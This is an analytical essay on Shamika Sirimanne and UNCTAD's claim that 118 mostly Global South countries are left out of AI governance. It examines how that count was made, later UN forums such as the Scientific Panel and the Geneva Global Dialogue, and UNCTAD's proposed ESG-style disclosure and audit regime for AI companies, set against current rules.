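# Shamika Sirimanne and UNCTAD on developing countries' exclusion from global AI governance

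## Shamika Sirimanne, UNCTAD and the argument they make

Shamika Sirimanne is a development economist who has held senior posts at UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), the United Nations body that studies trade and technology from the perspective of developing countries and advises their governments. She argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will widen the gap between rich and poor countries unless governments change the incentives of those who build it and countries agree on common rules for its use. UNCTAD makes a similar argument about AI governance, which is the set of laws, agreements, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. It says that a few rich countries dominate AI governance, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific), are party to none of seven major international initiatives.

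### UNCTAD and Sirimanne's career

UNCTAD was founded in 1964 and is based in Geneva. It has 195 member states and is the UN system's focal point for trade and development and the related questions of finance, technology and investment. UNCTAD's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) divides its work into research, building consensus among governments, and technical help to individual countries. It is a small organisation, with a regular budget of $84.1 million in 2025, a further $58.9 million in spending on technical cooperation, and 522 staff (including 73 posts abolished at the start of 2026). It cannot regulate companies or compel states, so any influence it has comes from the evidence it publishes and the meetings it convenes. Its secretary-general (Rebeca Grynspan in 2025) holds a different post from the Secretary-General of the UN.

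Sirimanne came to AI governance from trade and connectivity policy. UNCTAD's *Shamika N. Sirimanne*, a speaker's biography, lists a doctorate in economics, work for the World Bank and the Canadian finance ministry, and a post leading the economic policy team at the UN Economic Commission for Africa. She then directed a division of the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific, where her projects included a regional broadband network and a drought monitoring system. The Org's *Shamika Sirimanne*, an online career profile and not a strong source, dates the start of her UNCTAD directorship to June 2016.

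Sirimanne was director of UNCTAD's Division on Technology and Logistics and headed the secretariat of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), an intergovernmental forum on science and technology policy. According to UNCTAD's *Division on Technology and Logistics*, the division hosts the Commission and runs the organisation's largest technical cooperation programme, a customs system called ASYCUDA.

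By April 2025 she had become senior adviser to UNCTAD's secretary-general, the last post on record for her. It is uncertain whether she still held it in late 2026. An author page at Arab News still lists her as senior adviser, but the senior leadership page of UNCTAD's annual report, issued in 2026, does not include her. That page shows two officers-in-charge, Torbjörn Fredriksson and Angel González Sanz, alternating as head of her former division.

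### Who made the count, who wrote the report, who signed the column

The figure of 118 countries comes from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the UN Secretary-General set up in 2023, not from Sirimanne or UNCTAD. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (from here on, the 2025 report) repeats the figure, which was then presented to the public less precisely. In its press announcement, UNCTAD said that 118 countries "lack representation" in AI governance, without mentioning the seven initiatives. The Irish Times' *UN report calls for action to avoid AI divide* (2025) credited the figure to the 2025 report and quoted Grynspan. A reader of that article would naturally take the count for UNCTAD's own research.

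The 2025 report's acknowledgements say that Wai Kit (Jackie) Si Tou and Antonio Vezzani prepared it under the supervision of González Sanz. They also credit Sirimanne, with her surname misspelt, as the director under whose guidance the work was "initiated", which does not make her the author. The proposals examined later (public disclosure by AI companies, a shared AI facility and cooperation among developing countries) belong to UNCTAD as an institution, as does the thesis of the chapter on governance. That chapter, *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), argues that a few technology giants control AI and will probably put profit before social benefit, while developing countries have a large stake in the outcome and little influence over it. It concludes that governments should set international guidance that treats AI as a public good.

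Sirimanne made the argument under her own name in an April 2025 newspaper column, written with Xiaolan Fu, a professor of technology and international development at Oxford. Project Syndicate distributed the column, and the Taipei Times was among the papers that printed it. Fu also commented on the 2025 report as an outside expert, so the two texts share some origins. The column does not include the figure of 118.

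Two earlier statements of hers, which predate the count, do not either, but they show how her emphasis changed. When Burger (2021), in *New technologies can reinvigorate traditional production in developing countries*, quoted her on AI and other new technologies, she was optimistic and focused on domestic policy. She said developing countries could catch up if they aligned technology policy with industrial policy and stopped their ministries "working in silos". By April 2024 she was describing an international problem. Presenting a UN report on data, Sirimanne (2024), in *Introduction of the Report of the Secretary-General on Data for Development*, told delegates that unequal access to data and unequal control over it often make existing inequalities worse, with lower-income countries hit hardest. She noted that the report did not ask for a single global regime, an idea that "may appear impractical",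 and wanted a worldwide dialogue instead. She was speaking for the UN, so this caution may not reflect her own view. Arab News also lists her as a joint columnist with Taffere Tesfachew of the Tony Blair Institute, but the listing gives no article or subject, so it is not evidence of her views on AI.

### The column's argument

Sirimanne and Fu begin by arguing in the Taipei Times that market forces largely dictate what developers build, which leads to "an excessive focus on automation and monetizing personal data". The few countries leading the field put billions into applications that replace labour. Public subsidies do little to correct this because they tend to reward technical merit, often in the form of efficiency, with little regard for social effects. Instability tends to follow job losses. They give household robots as an example. Some ageing societies could use robots that are safe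 around frail people and can help with daily living or chronic illness, but developers at the frontier concentrate on robots that can run, jump and avoid obstacles outdoors.

Sirimanne and UNCTAD argue that poor infrastructure, limited skills and scarce resources hold back the use of AI in low- and middle-income countries. They warn that these countries stand to miss earlier diagnosis, treatments fitted to the patient, better training for medical staff, and tutoring that adapts to the pupil, and that the technological divide will widen inequality between countries if nobody acts. They call on governments to steer money toward AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, on developing countries to cooperate on tools suited to their own needs, and on activists to press both states and companies, as earlier movements did for women's suffrage and civil rights.

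The column makes two diagnoses and connects them only loosely. Misdirected incentives could cost a clerk in Ohio her job as easily as a clerk in Nairobi, and correcting them would not bring electricity to a single school. Sirimanne and Fu do not connect the two by giving a reason why labour-replacing AI should be worse for poor countries in particular. *Advancing Africa's Digital and AI Future Through Investment*, a paper from the consultancy BCG, gives one. According to the paper, other emerging economies grew through call centres, outsourced office work and labour-intensive manufacturing, and those routes are narrowing as robots and AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) transform those industries. If that is right, automation in rich countries can remove a poor country's path to growth before that country has adopted any AI itself, which makes the column's worry about automation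 considerably stronger.

A harder difficulty is that the governments best placed to change developers' incentives are those of the few countries where the developers are. The column gives these governments a reason to worry about unemployment at home, but much less reason to weigh the effects abroad, beyond an appeal to the common good. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, has since described the situation similarly, but he also points to geopolitics. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* quotes him as blaming "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" for the speed and direction of AI. Subsidies might redirect commercial interests, but they will not easily persuade a government that sees AI as a contest with a rival power to support household robots instead.

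The column cites only one project, Oxford's Inclusive Digital Model, as evidence that digital tools raise the incomes of marginalised people, and credits it with bringing women and young people into the digital economy. *Inclusive Digital Model (IDMODEL) project*, a web page from TMCD, the Oxford centre that ran the project, lists Fu as principal investigator, a connection the column does not mention. The project concerned digital skills in general, so it supports the claim about AI only by analogy.

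### Cheaper models and the AGI premise in late 2026

Two of the column's premises describe the state of the technology more than a year and a half ago and may now be out of date.

One of Sirimanne and Fu's arguments is that falling costs favour poorer countries. They observe that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost US$100 million to train and that a comparable model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek apparently cost a fraction of that. They were right about the supply of cheap models. *An Open Door*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, treats open models, which anyone may download and adapt, as a possible way to lower the barrier to entry for developing countries, and such models have stayed close to the frontier. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) put the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models.

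A government that downloads a free model still needs somewhere to run it, though, and access to computing infrastructure has changed much less. In the month the column appeared, the World Economic Forum's *How shared digital infrastructure can bridge the gap in Africa* (2025) reported that Africa had 18% of the world's population and less than 1% of its data centre capacity. BCG published the same two figures in 2026. Perhaps nobody had measured again in between, but the repetition hardly suggests that cheap models had led to more data centres. BCG adds that large language models support fewer than 2% of the continent's roughly 2,000 languages, and a low price does not help a farmer whose language the model cannot handle. The premise therefore holds for countries that already have power, connectivity and a widely used written language, and cheap models may even widen the gap between them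 and the poorest countries.

The other premise is that venture capital, which put US$131.5 billion into start-ups in 2024, was "largely chasing overhyped and speculative technologies such as artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people at all kinds of mental work. The column favours narrower models for reading medical scans or predicting disasters, but gives no breakdown of the money to support the word "largely". "Speculative" is also hard to defend now that general-purpose models produce new mathematics. Terence Tao (July 2026), in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", worked through a disproof, found with the AI model Fable, of a long-standing conjecture in algebra. The preference for narrower models also conflicts with the column's praise for personal tutors and language teachers, since general-purpose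 language models are good at both jobs. Whether investors overpaid is a separate question. The complaint about distribution holds even if AGI is achievable. If anything, systems that can do most mental work make it more urgent to ask who owns them.

### Shared rules, the CSTD and the Global Digital Compact

Sirimanne and Fu name four priorities for the rules. Transparency means that people can discern and explain how an AI system reaches its decisions. Data sovereignty means protecting the control that individuals and countries have over their own data. Harm prevention means prohibiting applications that undermine human rights. They do not define equitable access, though in the next sentence of the Taipei Times text they mention joint initiatives to build infrastructure and skills. Their definition of data sovereignty leaves room for a conflict they do not address. A state may insist on controlling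 its citizens' data in order to watch them, and Sirimanne and Fu themselves list mass surveillance among the harms of AI. They do not say whether the citizen's or the state's claim should prevail.

They add that the UN can help shape global regulation through "inclusive platforms" such as the CSTD. Sirimanne had run the CSTD's secretariat, which the byline does not mention, so she knew how it worked but was also recommending her former office. The recommendation has some merit, since the Commission chose science and technology "in the age of artificial intelligence" as its theme for the following year at its April 2025 session, as CSTD (2026) records. But the Commission is a subsidiary of the UN's Economic and Social Council and can only study and recommend, not bind anyone. The UN's member states had also, by then, already decided to take most of the work on AI elsewhere.

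They did so in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it covers only the non-military domain, which excludes military AI. It committed states to an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* traces both ideas to the Advisory Body. The General Assembly established the panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

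The Compact asked the CSTD to set up a working group on data governance. According to the CSTD's *Working Group on Data Governance Terms of Reference* (2025), the group has 27 member states and 27 non-governmental members and is due to report on its progress to the General Assembly at the session that opened in September 2026. Data sovereignty is therefore the only one of the column's four priorities for which the Commission has a clear mandate from the Assembly.

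The Compact also addresses funding, in guarded language. The paragraph reproduced in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* calls on the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building (the training and resources countries need to use AI) and to take account of the Advisory Body's proposal for a global fund. It seeks contributions from companies and philanthropists in particular and does not oblige any state to pay.

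UNCTAD's part in the Compact is mainly outside the provisions on AI. Together with UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, it leads on the objective of including everyone in the digital economy. In *Digital Cooperation Day, 80th UN General Assembly*, in September 2025, UNCTAD said this required electricity, connectivity and computing power, open and accountable data, and widespread teaching of AI skills. It also noted that two-thirds of developed countries had adopted a national AI strategy, compared with only six of the least developed countries. A government that has not worked out what it wants from AI will struggle to use a seat in any of these forums.

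## The 118 countries: how they were counted and what has changed since

The figure of 118 in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) is a tally of signatures. The Advisory Body picked seven initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the UN's 193 member states had joined each. The seven are:

- the AI Principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries (2019), which were the first intergovernmental standards on AI;
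- the AI Principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019);
- the Council of Europe group that drafted the first legally binding treaty on AI (2022–2024);
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a body for joint research and pilot projects (2022);
- the G7 statement on the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for advanced AI systems (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most capable ("frontier") models, from the first AI safety summit (2023);
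- the Seoul ministerial statement, from the second summit (2024).

In slides about its work, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI said it counted a country as a party if that country had co-signed the intergovernmental text. Membership in the European Union or the African Union was not enough, so a signature by the EU did not raise its 27 members' scores.

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States are party to all seven. Two countries are party to six, five to five, seven to four, ten to three, 23 to two and 21 to one. That leaves 118 with none, distributed very unevenly among the UN's regional groups:

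| Regional group | Members | Party to none | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

Only six African countries had joined anything on the list. The scores add up to 211, and the G7 countries account for 49 of that total, or nearly a quarter.

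### Weaknesses of the count

The sample leaves out everything the UN itself had adopted: the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. If the Advisory Body had included any of these, the count of 118 would have fallen to almost zero. The exclusion is defensible because the question was whether forums outside the UN represent the world, and including UN texts would have hidden the answer. But anyone who cites the number then has to say that it covers only initiatives outside the UN. UNCTAD's 2025 report omits this qualifier and refers simply to "seven major international initiatives". The sample also leaves out regional agreements, so a country's work on AI inside the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations does not count.

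The highest scores partly reflect which initiatives UNCTAD counted. Only a G7 member could score seven, since one of the texts is the G7's own. The initiatives also overlap. UNCTAD describes the G20 principles as a follow-up to the OECD's and the Seoul text as a follow-up to Bletchley. Neither point affects the count of 118 countries with no entries. Removing the G7 statement would leave that count unchanged because its signatories would still have six entries each.

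Joining an initiative is also a poor measure of influence. No member of the Western group scored zero, and that group includes San Marino, which UNCTAD lists among the first signatories of the Council of Europe treaty. San Marino has little say over how AI companies behave. For this treaty alone, the Advisory Body counted membership of the drafting group instead of signatures. That is arguably the best of the seven measures, because it records who took part while the wording could still change.

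The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI acknowledged in a footnote that several of the initiatives, including the OECD principles and the Hiroshima process, are open to countries that did not start them. Some of the 118 may therefore have stayed out by choice. But some of the 75 countries counted in at least one initiative probably only signed up to principles that others had already written. If they are included, more than 118 countries did not help write the rules.

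UNCTAD's publicity claimed more than the count supports, since a country can take part in a discussion without signing any of the seven selected texts. UNCTAD's press release *AI’s $4.8 trillion future* describes the 118 countries as "absent from major AI governance discussions". UNCTAD's *From divides to dialogue* (2025), published that October, says they "remain absent". Yet UN members had already adopted the Global Digital Compact, which includes commitments on AI, by consensus three days after the Advisory Body published its count.

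UNCTAD could reply that the discussions left out of the count were not the ones where governments were making rules for frontier AI. This reply has some merit. Bletchley and Seoul dealt directly with the most capable models, and the Seoul text proposed a network of national AI safety institutes. The Council of Europe produced a binding treaty, whereas none of the 29 AI-specific documents from the UN and related organisations in the Advisory Body's survey is binding. The reply is weaker for the rest of the list, since the OECD, G20 and G7 texts are not binding either. Private firms also make many of the most important decisions internally, on training data, safeguards and when to release a model.

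The Advisory Body's better evidence of harm is its observation that the major initiatives paid relatively little attention to subjects some regions consider priorities, including access to computing power, the governance of training data, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in war. It also conceded that selectivity is "understandable at an early stage of governance", when countries are still experimenting and competing over norms.

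Nine of the world's top 60 AI nations are among the 118, according to the Advisory Body's slides, so a country can have a sizeable AI sector and still belong to none of the initiatives counted. The other 51 had joined at least one, and 109 of the 118 were not in the top 60. Membership seems to track a country's AI capacity fairly closely. UNCTAD treats exclusion from governance as a cause of the AI divide, but these numbers are equally consistent with exclusion being a result of it.

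### The Paris and New Delhi declarations

The Advisory Body expected its analysis to be out of date within months. Two more summits in the Bletchley series have since issued declarations. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both taken part in every initiative counted, declined to sign. A tally of signatures would show this as a small loss of representation for both countries, even though they are among those with the most influence over AI.

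The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first in the series to be held in the Global South. By March, 92 countries had signed its declaration, according to a policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. The figure of 118 is therefore obsolete. Only 75 countries had any entry in the 2024 count, so even if all of them signed the declaration, at least 17 signatories must have come from the 118. Adding the declaration to the sample would reduce the figure to at most 101, and probably fewer, since it is unlikely that all 75 signed. The change would come mostly from smaller countries. India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa belong to the G20 and were never among the 118.

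It is unclear how much the new signatories gained, since the declaration pursues its shared ambitions on access to AI, skills, science and energy-efficient infrastructure mostly through voluntary platforms and guiding principles. Companies made separate commitments to study how people use AI and to test their systems in more languages. According to the South Centre's brief, the companies are to report on their progress through established mechanisms such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, so a summit centred on developing countries relied for its follow-up on a process that began with the G7.

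### The Scientific Panel

The General Assembly's scientific panel and global dialogue are a more serious answer to the complaint about representation, because they were designed to be open to the whole UN membership. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and does not make rules. The Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and more than a third of the UN's members did not vote. The panellists serve for three years in a personal capacity. They chose Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, to chair the Panel with Bengio.

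The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists each member's country. Fifteen members are from the Western group, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The Western group has 37.5% of the Panel but only 15% of the UN's member states. Still, the eight African members each come from a different country, and only six African countries had joined any of the seven initiatives, so at least two of the eight must come from the 118 countries.

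The Panel found that a few actors control most of what goes into frontier AI. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. US institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and institutions elsewhere 13. Developers build and test models for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages spoken worldwide, although the Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 now have the data and digital foundations for meaningful inclusion.

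The Panel's main argument is that the AI divide includes unequal "capacity to influence" how AI develops, as well as unequal access to it. Countries that depend on foreign models and cloud services may be able to use AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. Safety testing is one of the Panel's examples. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and their safeguards may miss local forms of misuse, such as a mobile money scam in a local East African language. A government that can't test models itself would struggle to discover these problems, let alone get them fixed.

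This supports Sirimanne and UNCTAD on the substance, but the Panel adds that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. If so, some countries with high scores in the Advisory Body's count are signing texts on systems they cannot assess.

Five months after New Delhi, the Panel also repeated the figure of 118. It credited the number to UNCTAD, not to the Advisory Body, and described the countries as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". In the South Centre paper *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, Danish (2026) had asked the Panel in April to map the forums that deal with AI, who takes part in them and whether they reflect developing countries' priorities. Such a map would be a far better measure than the 2024 tally. The Panel could still include one in its first comprehensive report, which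 the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing, that all 193 member states attended. The United Nations counts 163 country delegations. If those delegations all represented member states, at least 88 of the 118 countries must have been there, so most of them could no longer be described as "absent".

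The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, but no rules. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers in its notice *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The notice also lists calls for more computing power, data, skills and institutional capacity in developing countries. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw "four areas of emerging convergence". One is that AI can serve development if countries build capacity and do not merely obtain access. Another is that gaps in infrastructure and skills still determine who can develop and govern AI.

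Agreement this general was easy to reach, and the preparations were more revealing. More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A forum that includes nearly every government will therefore tend to discuss development. UNCTAD wants this, but it may also give companies and safety researchers a reason to take their concerns to smaller meetings.

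At the Brookings discussion that followed, more than one participant saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the talk abstract. Santosh Sidgel, who runs a digital rights organisation in Kathmandu, had both impressions. In *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, Sidgel (2026) calls the Dialogue important and useful but writes that the realities of developing countries "received comparatively less attention". He could attend because a project to widen participation in AI governance supported him, which suggests that even an open meeting in Geneva can be hard to attend without support.

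### Southern complaints and the American position

In a policy brief, the South Centre makes the same point about venues. The Dialogue's first two sessions are in Geneva and New York, where visas and logistics keep people away, and the South Centre proposes holding the third in the Global South. It also complains that too many forums with overlapping agendas have pushed developing countries' priorities aside. This problem is different from the exclusion that the count measures. A small foreign ministry could have a seat in every forum and still be unable to send anyone competent to most of them, so adding new bodies may make the overload worse.

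The South Centre argued in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that discussions of AI governance are legitimate only if the Global South has an equal voice in them. It asked for a part in setting standards and safety tests, and for regulation that aims at "interoperability, not uniformity", so that each country keeps room to make its own rules.

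Civil society groups from developing countries wanted tighter constraints. Third World Network's *Third World Economics* (2026) reports that two of their coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, jointly called for a binding UN treaty on human rights abuses by corporations and a worldwide moratorium on selling or using high-risk systems such as remote biometric recognition and social scoring. They also wanted rich and poor countries to carry "common but differentiated responsibilities". Some governments in the South, particularly those that already use AI to watch their citizens, would resist a moratorium as firmly as any company would, so including a government in AI governance does not necessarily give its people a say.

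The South Centre's first demand was that countries should be able to treat training data as a sovereign resource, control how others mine it and share in the profits. At the UN, the CSTD's working group on data governance handles most of this question. UNCTAD says the group's brief covers basic principles of data governance for development, ways to make national and regional data systems work together, the sharing of benefits from data, and safe data flows across borders. These aims conflict, because a country that keeps tight control of its data will restrict those flows. The group owed the General Assembly only a progress report, not a settlement among its members.

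The United States shows little interest in writing rules at the UN. It sent a working-level official to Geneva, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe US federal policy as voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. The United States is therefore very unlikely to accept licensing from the General Assembly.

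The United States prefers coalitions of its own choosing. Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, and 34 other nations joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. This approach has a practical advantage, since small groups of willing countries can act faster than 193 states can. It doesn't always exclude developing countries either. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue. But the leading country decides who is invited and sets the agenda, and UNCTAD objects to that arrangement.

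The United States has three-quarters of the computing power in the Panel's figures, so it can probably make any UN rule on frontier AI ineffective by staying out of it. China is building an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. The Dialogue is less secure than either power's project. Its second session is due in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

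## A public disclosure system for AI companies, modelled on ESG reporting

No UN forum can make AI companies account publicly for their decisions. In the 2025 report, UNCTAD proposes that governments require companies, particularly those deploying large-scale systems, to disclose how their AI works and what effects it has. The proposal is modelled on ESG reporting, in which companies publish their environmental, social and governance record, such as their emissions, working conditions and board oversight.

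### How the system would work

A company would start with an impact assessment, measuring a system's effects on the environment, employment, human rights, safety and inclusion before and after deployment. The employment section would cover jobs, wages and working conditions, and how the company planned to support affected workers. UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence* (2025), a policy brief based on the report, adds the energy and water that models and data centres consume.

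The company would also publish a report explaining how its algorithms reach decisions, how it collects, uses and manages data, and what it does to keep the system fair. Auditors would check the assessment and the report, and a company that met the ethical and transparency criteria would receive a certificate.

Reporting would be voluntary at first and become mandatory once the standards were well developed. UNCTAD points to stock exchanges, many of which require listed companies to publish an ESG report or explain why they can't ("comply or explain"). It suggests similar oversight for AI, in which companies that fail to meet the standards could face fines or restrictions on deploying particular systems.

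UNCTAD's main cautions are that small firms may need help to comply, especially in developing countries, and that the rules must be flexible. Large firms can afford lawyers and compliance staff, while small ones may have to take the money from innovation. Flexibility is needed because AI changes quickly and requirements soon go out of date. The two cautions are in tension, since every revision adds to small firms' costs. The policy brief repeats only the one about flexibility.

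The proposal doesn't specify who would accredit the auditors, who would pay them or who would decide when the standards were ready. The last omission is the most serious. If reporting stays voluntary until the standards are settled, companies that dislike reporting have a reason to delay them, and UNCTAD itself expects self-regulation to be ineffective.

### An illustration: credit scoring in a low-income country

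Suppose a foreign company plans to launch a lending app in a low-income country, using a model that scores applicants from their mobile phone records. The case and its figures are invented.

Before the launch, the company files its first impact assessment. It estimates how many loan officers could lose work and how much energy and water the system will use, and it reports whether the model treats some groups worse than others. In tests, the model approves 60% of men and 57% of women. The central bank and the data protection authority read the assessment and could ask for another test before the launch, perhaps on farmers who are paid once a year.

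At launch, the company publishes its report on which phone records it uses, how they affect the score, how long it keeps them and how a rejected applicant can appeal. Few borrowers will read the report, but journalists, consumer groups and rival lenders might. An auditor examines a sample of decisions, compares them with the report and certifies the company.

A year later, the company files a second assessment based on real loan decisions. The model has approved 61% of men and 45% of women, so the gap has grown from three percentage points to 16. The regulator could demand an explanation, fine the company, or stop it from rejecting people on the model's score alone until it fixes the problem. The second filing is the most useful part of the design because laboratory tests could not have revealed this gap.

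The example favours UNCTAD because lenders usually need a licence, which gives the regulator some power over them. If the lender were a local start-up using a foreign developer's general-purpose model, the regulator could punish the start-up but would have little power over the developer. The start-up also might not know what data the developer had used to train the model.

### The record of ESG reporting

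UNCTAD finds "valuable lessons" in the evolution of ESG reporting but does not examine how well it has worked. The agencies that rate companies on ESG often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compares six prominent agencies and divides their disagreement into three parts: which subjects an agency covers, how it measures each one and how much weight it gives it. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement. An earlier version of the study covered five agencies, and MIT Sloan put the average correlation between their ratings at 0.61, much lower than the correlation between credit ratings.

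These results concern raters' verdicts rather than companies' own reports, but UNCTAD's certificate would also be a verdict. In the lending example, one auditor might compare approval rates for all men and all women, while another might compare only men and women with equal incomes. The lender could fail the first test and pass the second, and would then prefer to hire the second auditor.

A single official measure would stop companies from shopping around, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate. They also find that the ratings contain some real information despite the disagreement, especially about stock returns. For AI, it would probably be safer to standardise the raw figures, such as approval rates by sex and region, and let different auditors and researchers interpret them.

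The evidence that mandatory reporting changes what companies do is thinner. Krueger, Sautner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World*, found that mandates make a company's shares easier to trade. The effect was strongest where government institutions imposed the rules and did not let companies explain non-compliance instead of complying. This counts against borrowing the stock exchanges' approach, although easier trading benefits investors and reveals little about how a company treats workers or customers. A 2021 draft of the paper also reported that harmful ESG incidents became less likely after mandates, but this is weak support for UNCTAD because the published version's abstract omits the result.

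Disclosure can also improve one kind of conduct at the expense of another. In *The Externalities of ESG Disclosure*, Jiang, Kang and Liang (2024) studied Chinese firms during a national campaign against poverty. Firms that had to disclose their contributions to the campaign in their ESG reports donated more than other firms but also polluted more, especially if they were short of money or faced strong competition. Similarly, a lender that had to publish its approval rates for women might approve more women but charge them higher interest. UNCTAD's broad list of impacts offers some protection against this, as long as companies must report on all of them.

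ESG reporting also relies on investors, who can sell their shares if they dislike a report. A rejected borrower in a poor country has no such option, so AI disclosure would depend more on regulators than ESG reporting does.

The European Union's recent experience suggests that mandatory reporting may not last. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover. The earlier rules were due to cover most companies with more than 250 employees. The EU made the cuts to reduce costs and help European firms compete. They show that companies' complaints about cost can reverse the shift from voluntary to mandatory reporting that UNCTAD relies on, even if the reports are useful. Such thresholds would also work badly for AI, because a company with a few hundred employees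 can serve millions of people.

### AI disclosure rules in 2026

The closest match to UNCTAD's voluntary stage is the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process, which the OECD has run since February 2025. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Most reports did not clearly separate what the company already did from what it planned to do, and they rarely gave error rates or test results. Bogen and colleagues add that companies may resist making reports easier to compare because this could expose their weaknesses.

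Organisations can publish these reports without an audit. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not verify the substance of the report, so a listing is not a certification. The only penalty is removal, which the OECD may impose on an organisation that gives inaccurate information or acts against its own report.

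The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in May with a simpler form and separate guidance for model developers, application developers and deployers. More than 50 organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, pledged to use it. Separate guidance for each role should help firms like the start-up in the lending example. Bogen and colleagues found that specialised providers often could not answer questions about data quality or risk because they knew little about their suppliers' models.

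The EU's binding AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to prepare technical documentation, including the model's energy use, that regulators can request. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, is narrower. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

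The White House's accord with six companies provides for outside auditors, which the other three don't require. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' work.

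The auditors will examine controls on dangerous capabilities and on models that break into other systems. They report to a committee of each company's board, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. UNCTAD wanted audits so that outsiders could trust what a company publishes, whereas these audits mainly inform the company's own directors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but UNCTAD's proposal does not answer the question.

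| | Impact assessment | Public report | Outside audit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima framework | Asks whether companies do one | Yes, voluntary | Not required | Removal from the list |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Systemic risks, for the most capable models | Summary of training data | Not required, but regulators can run their own evaluation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
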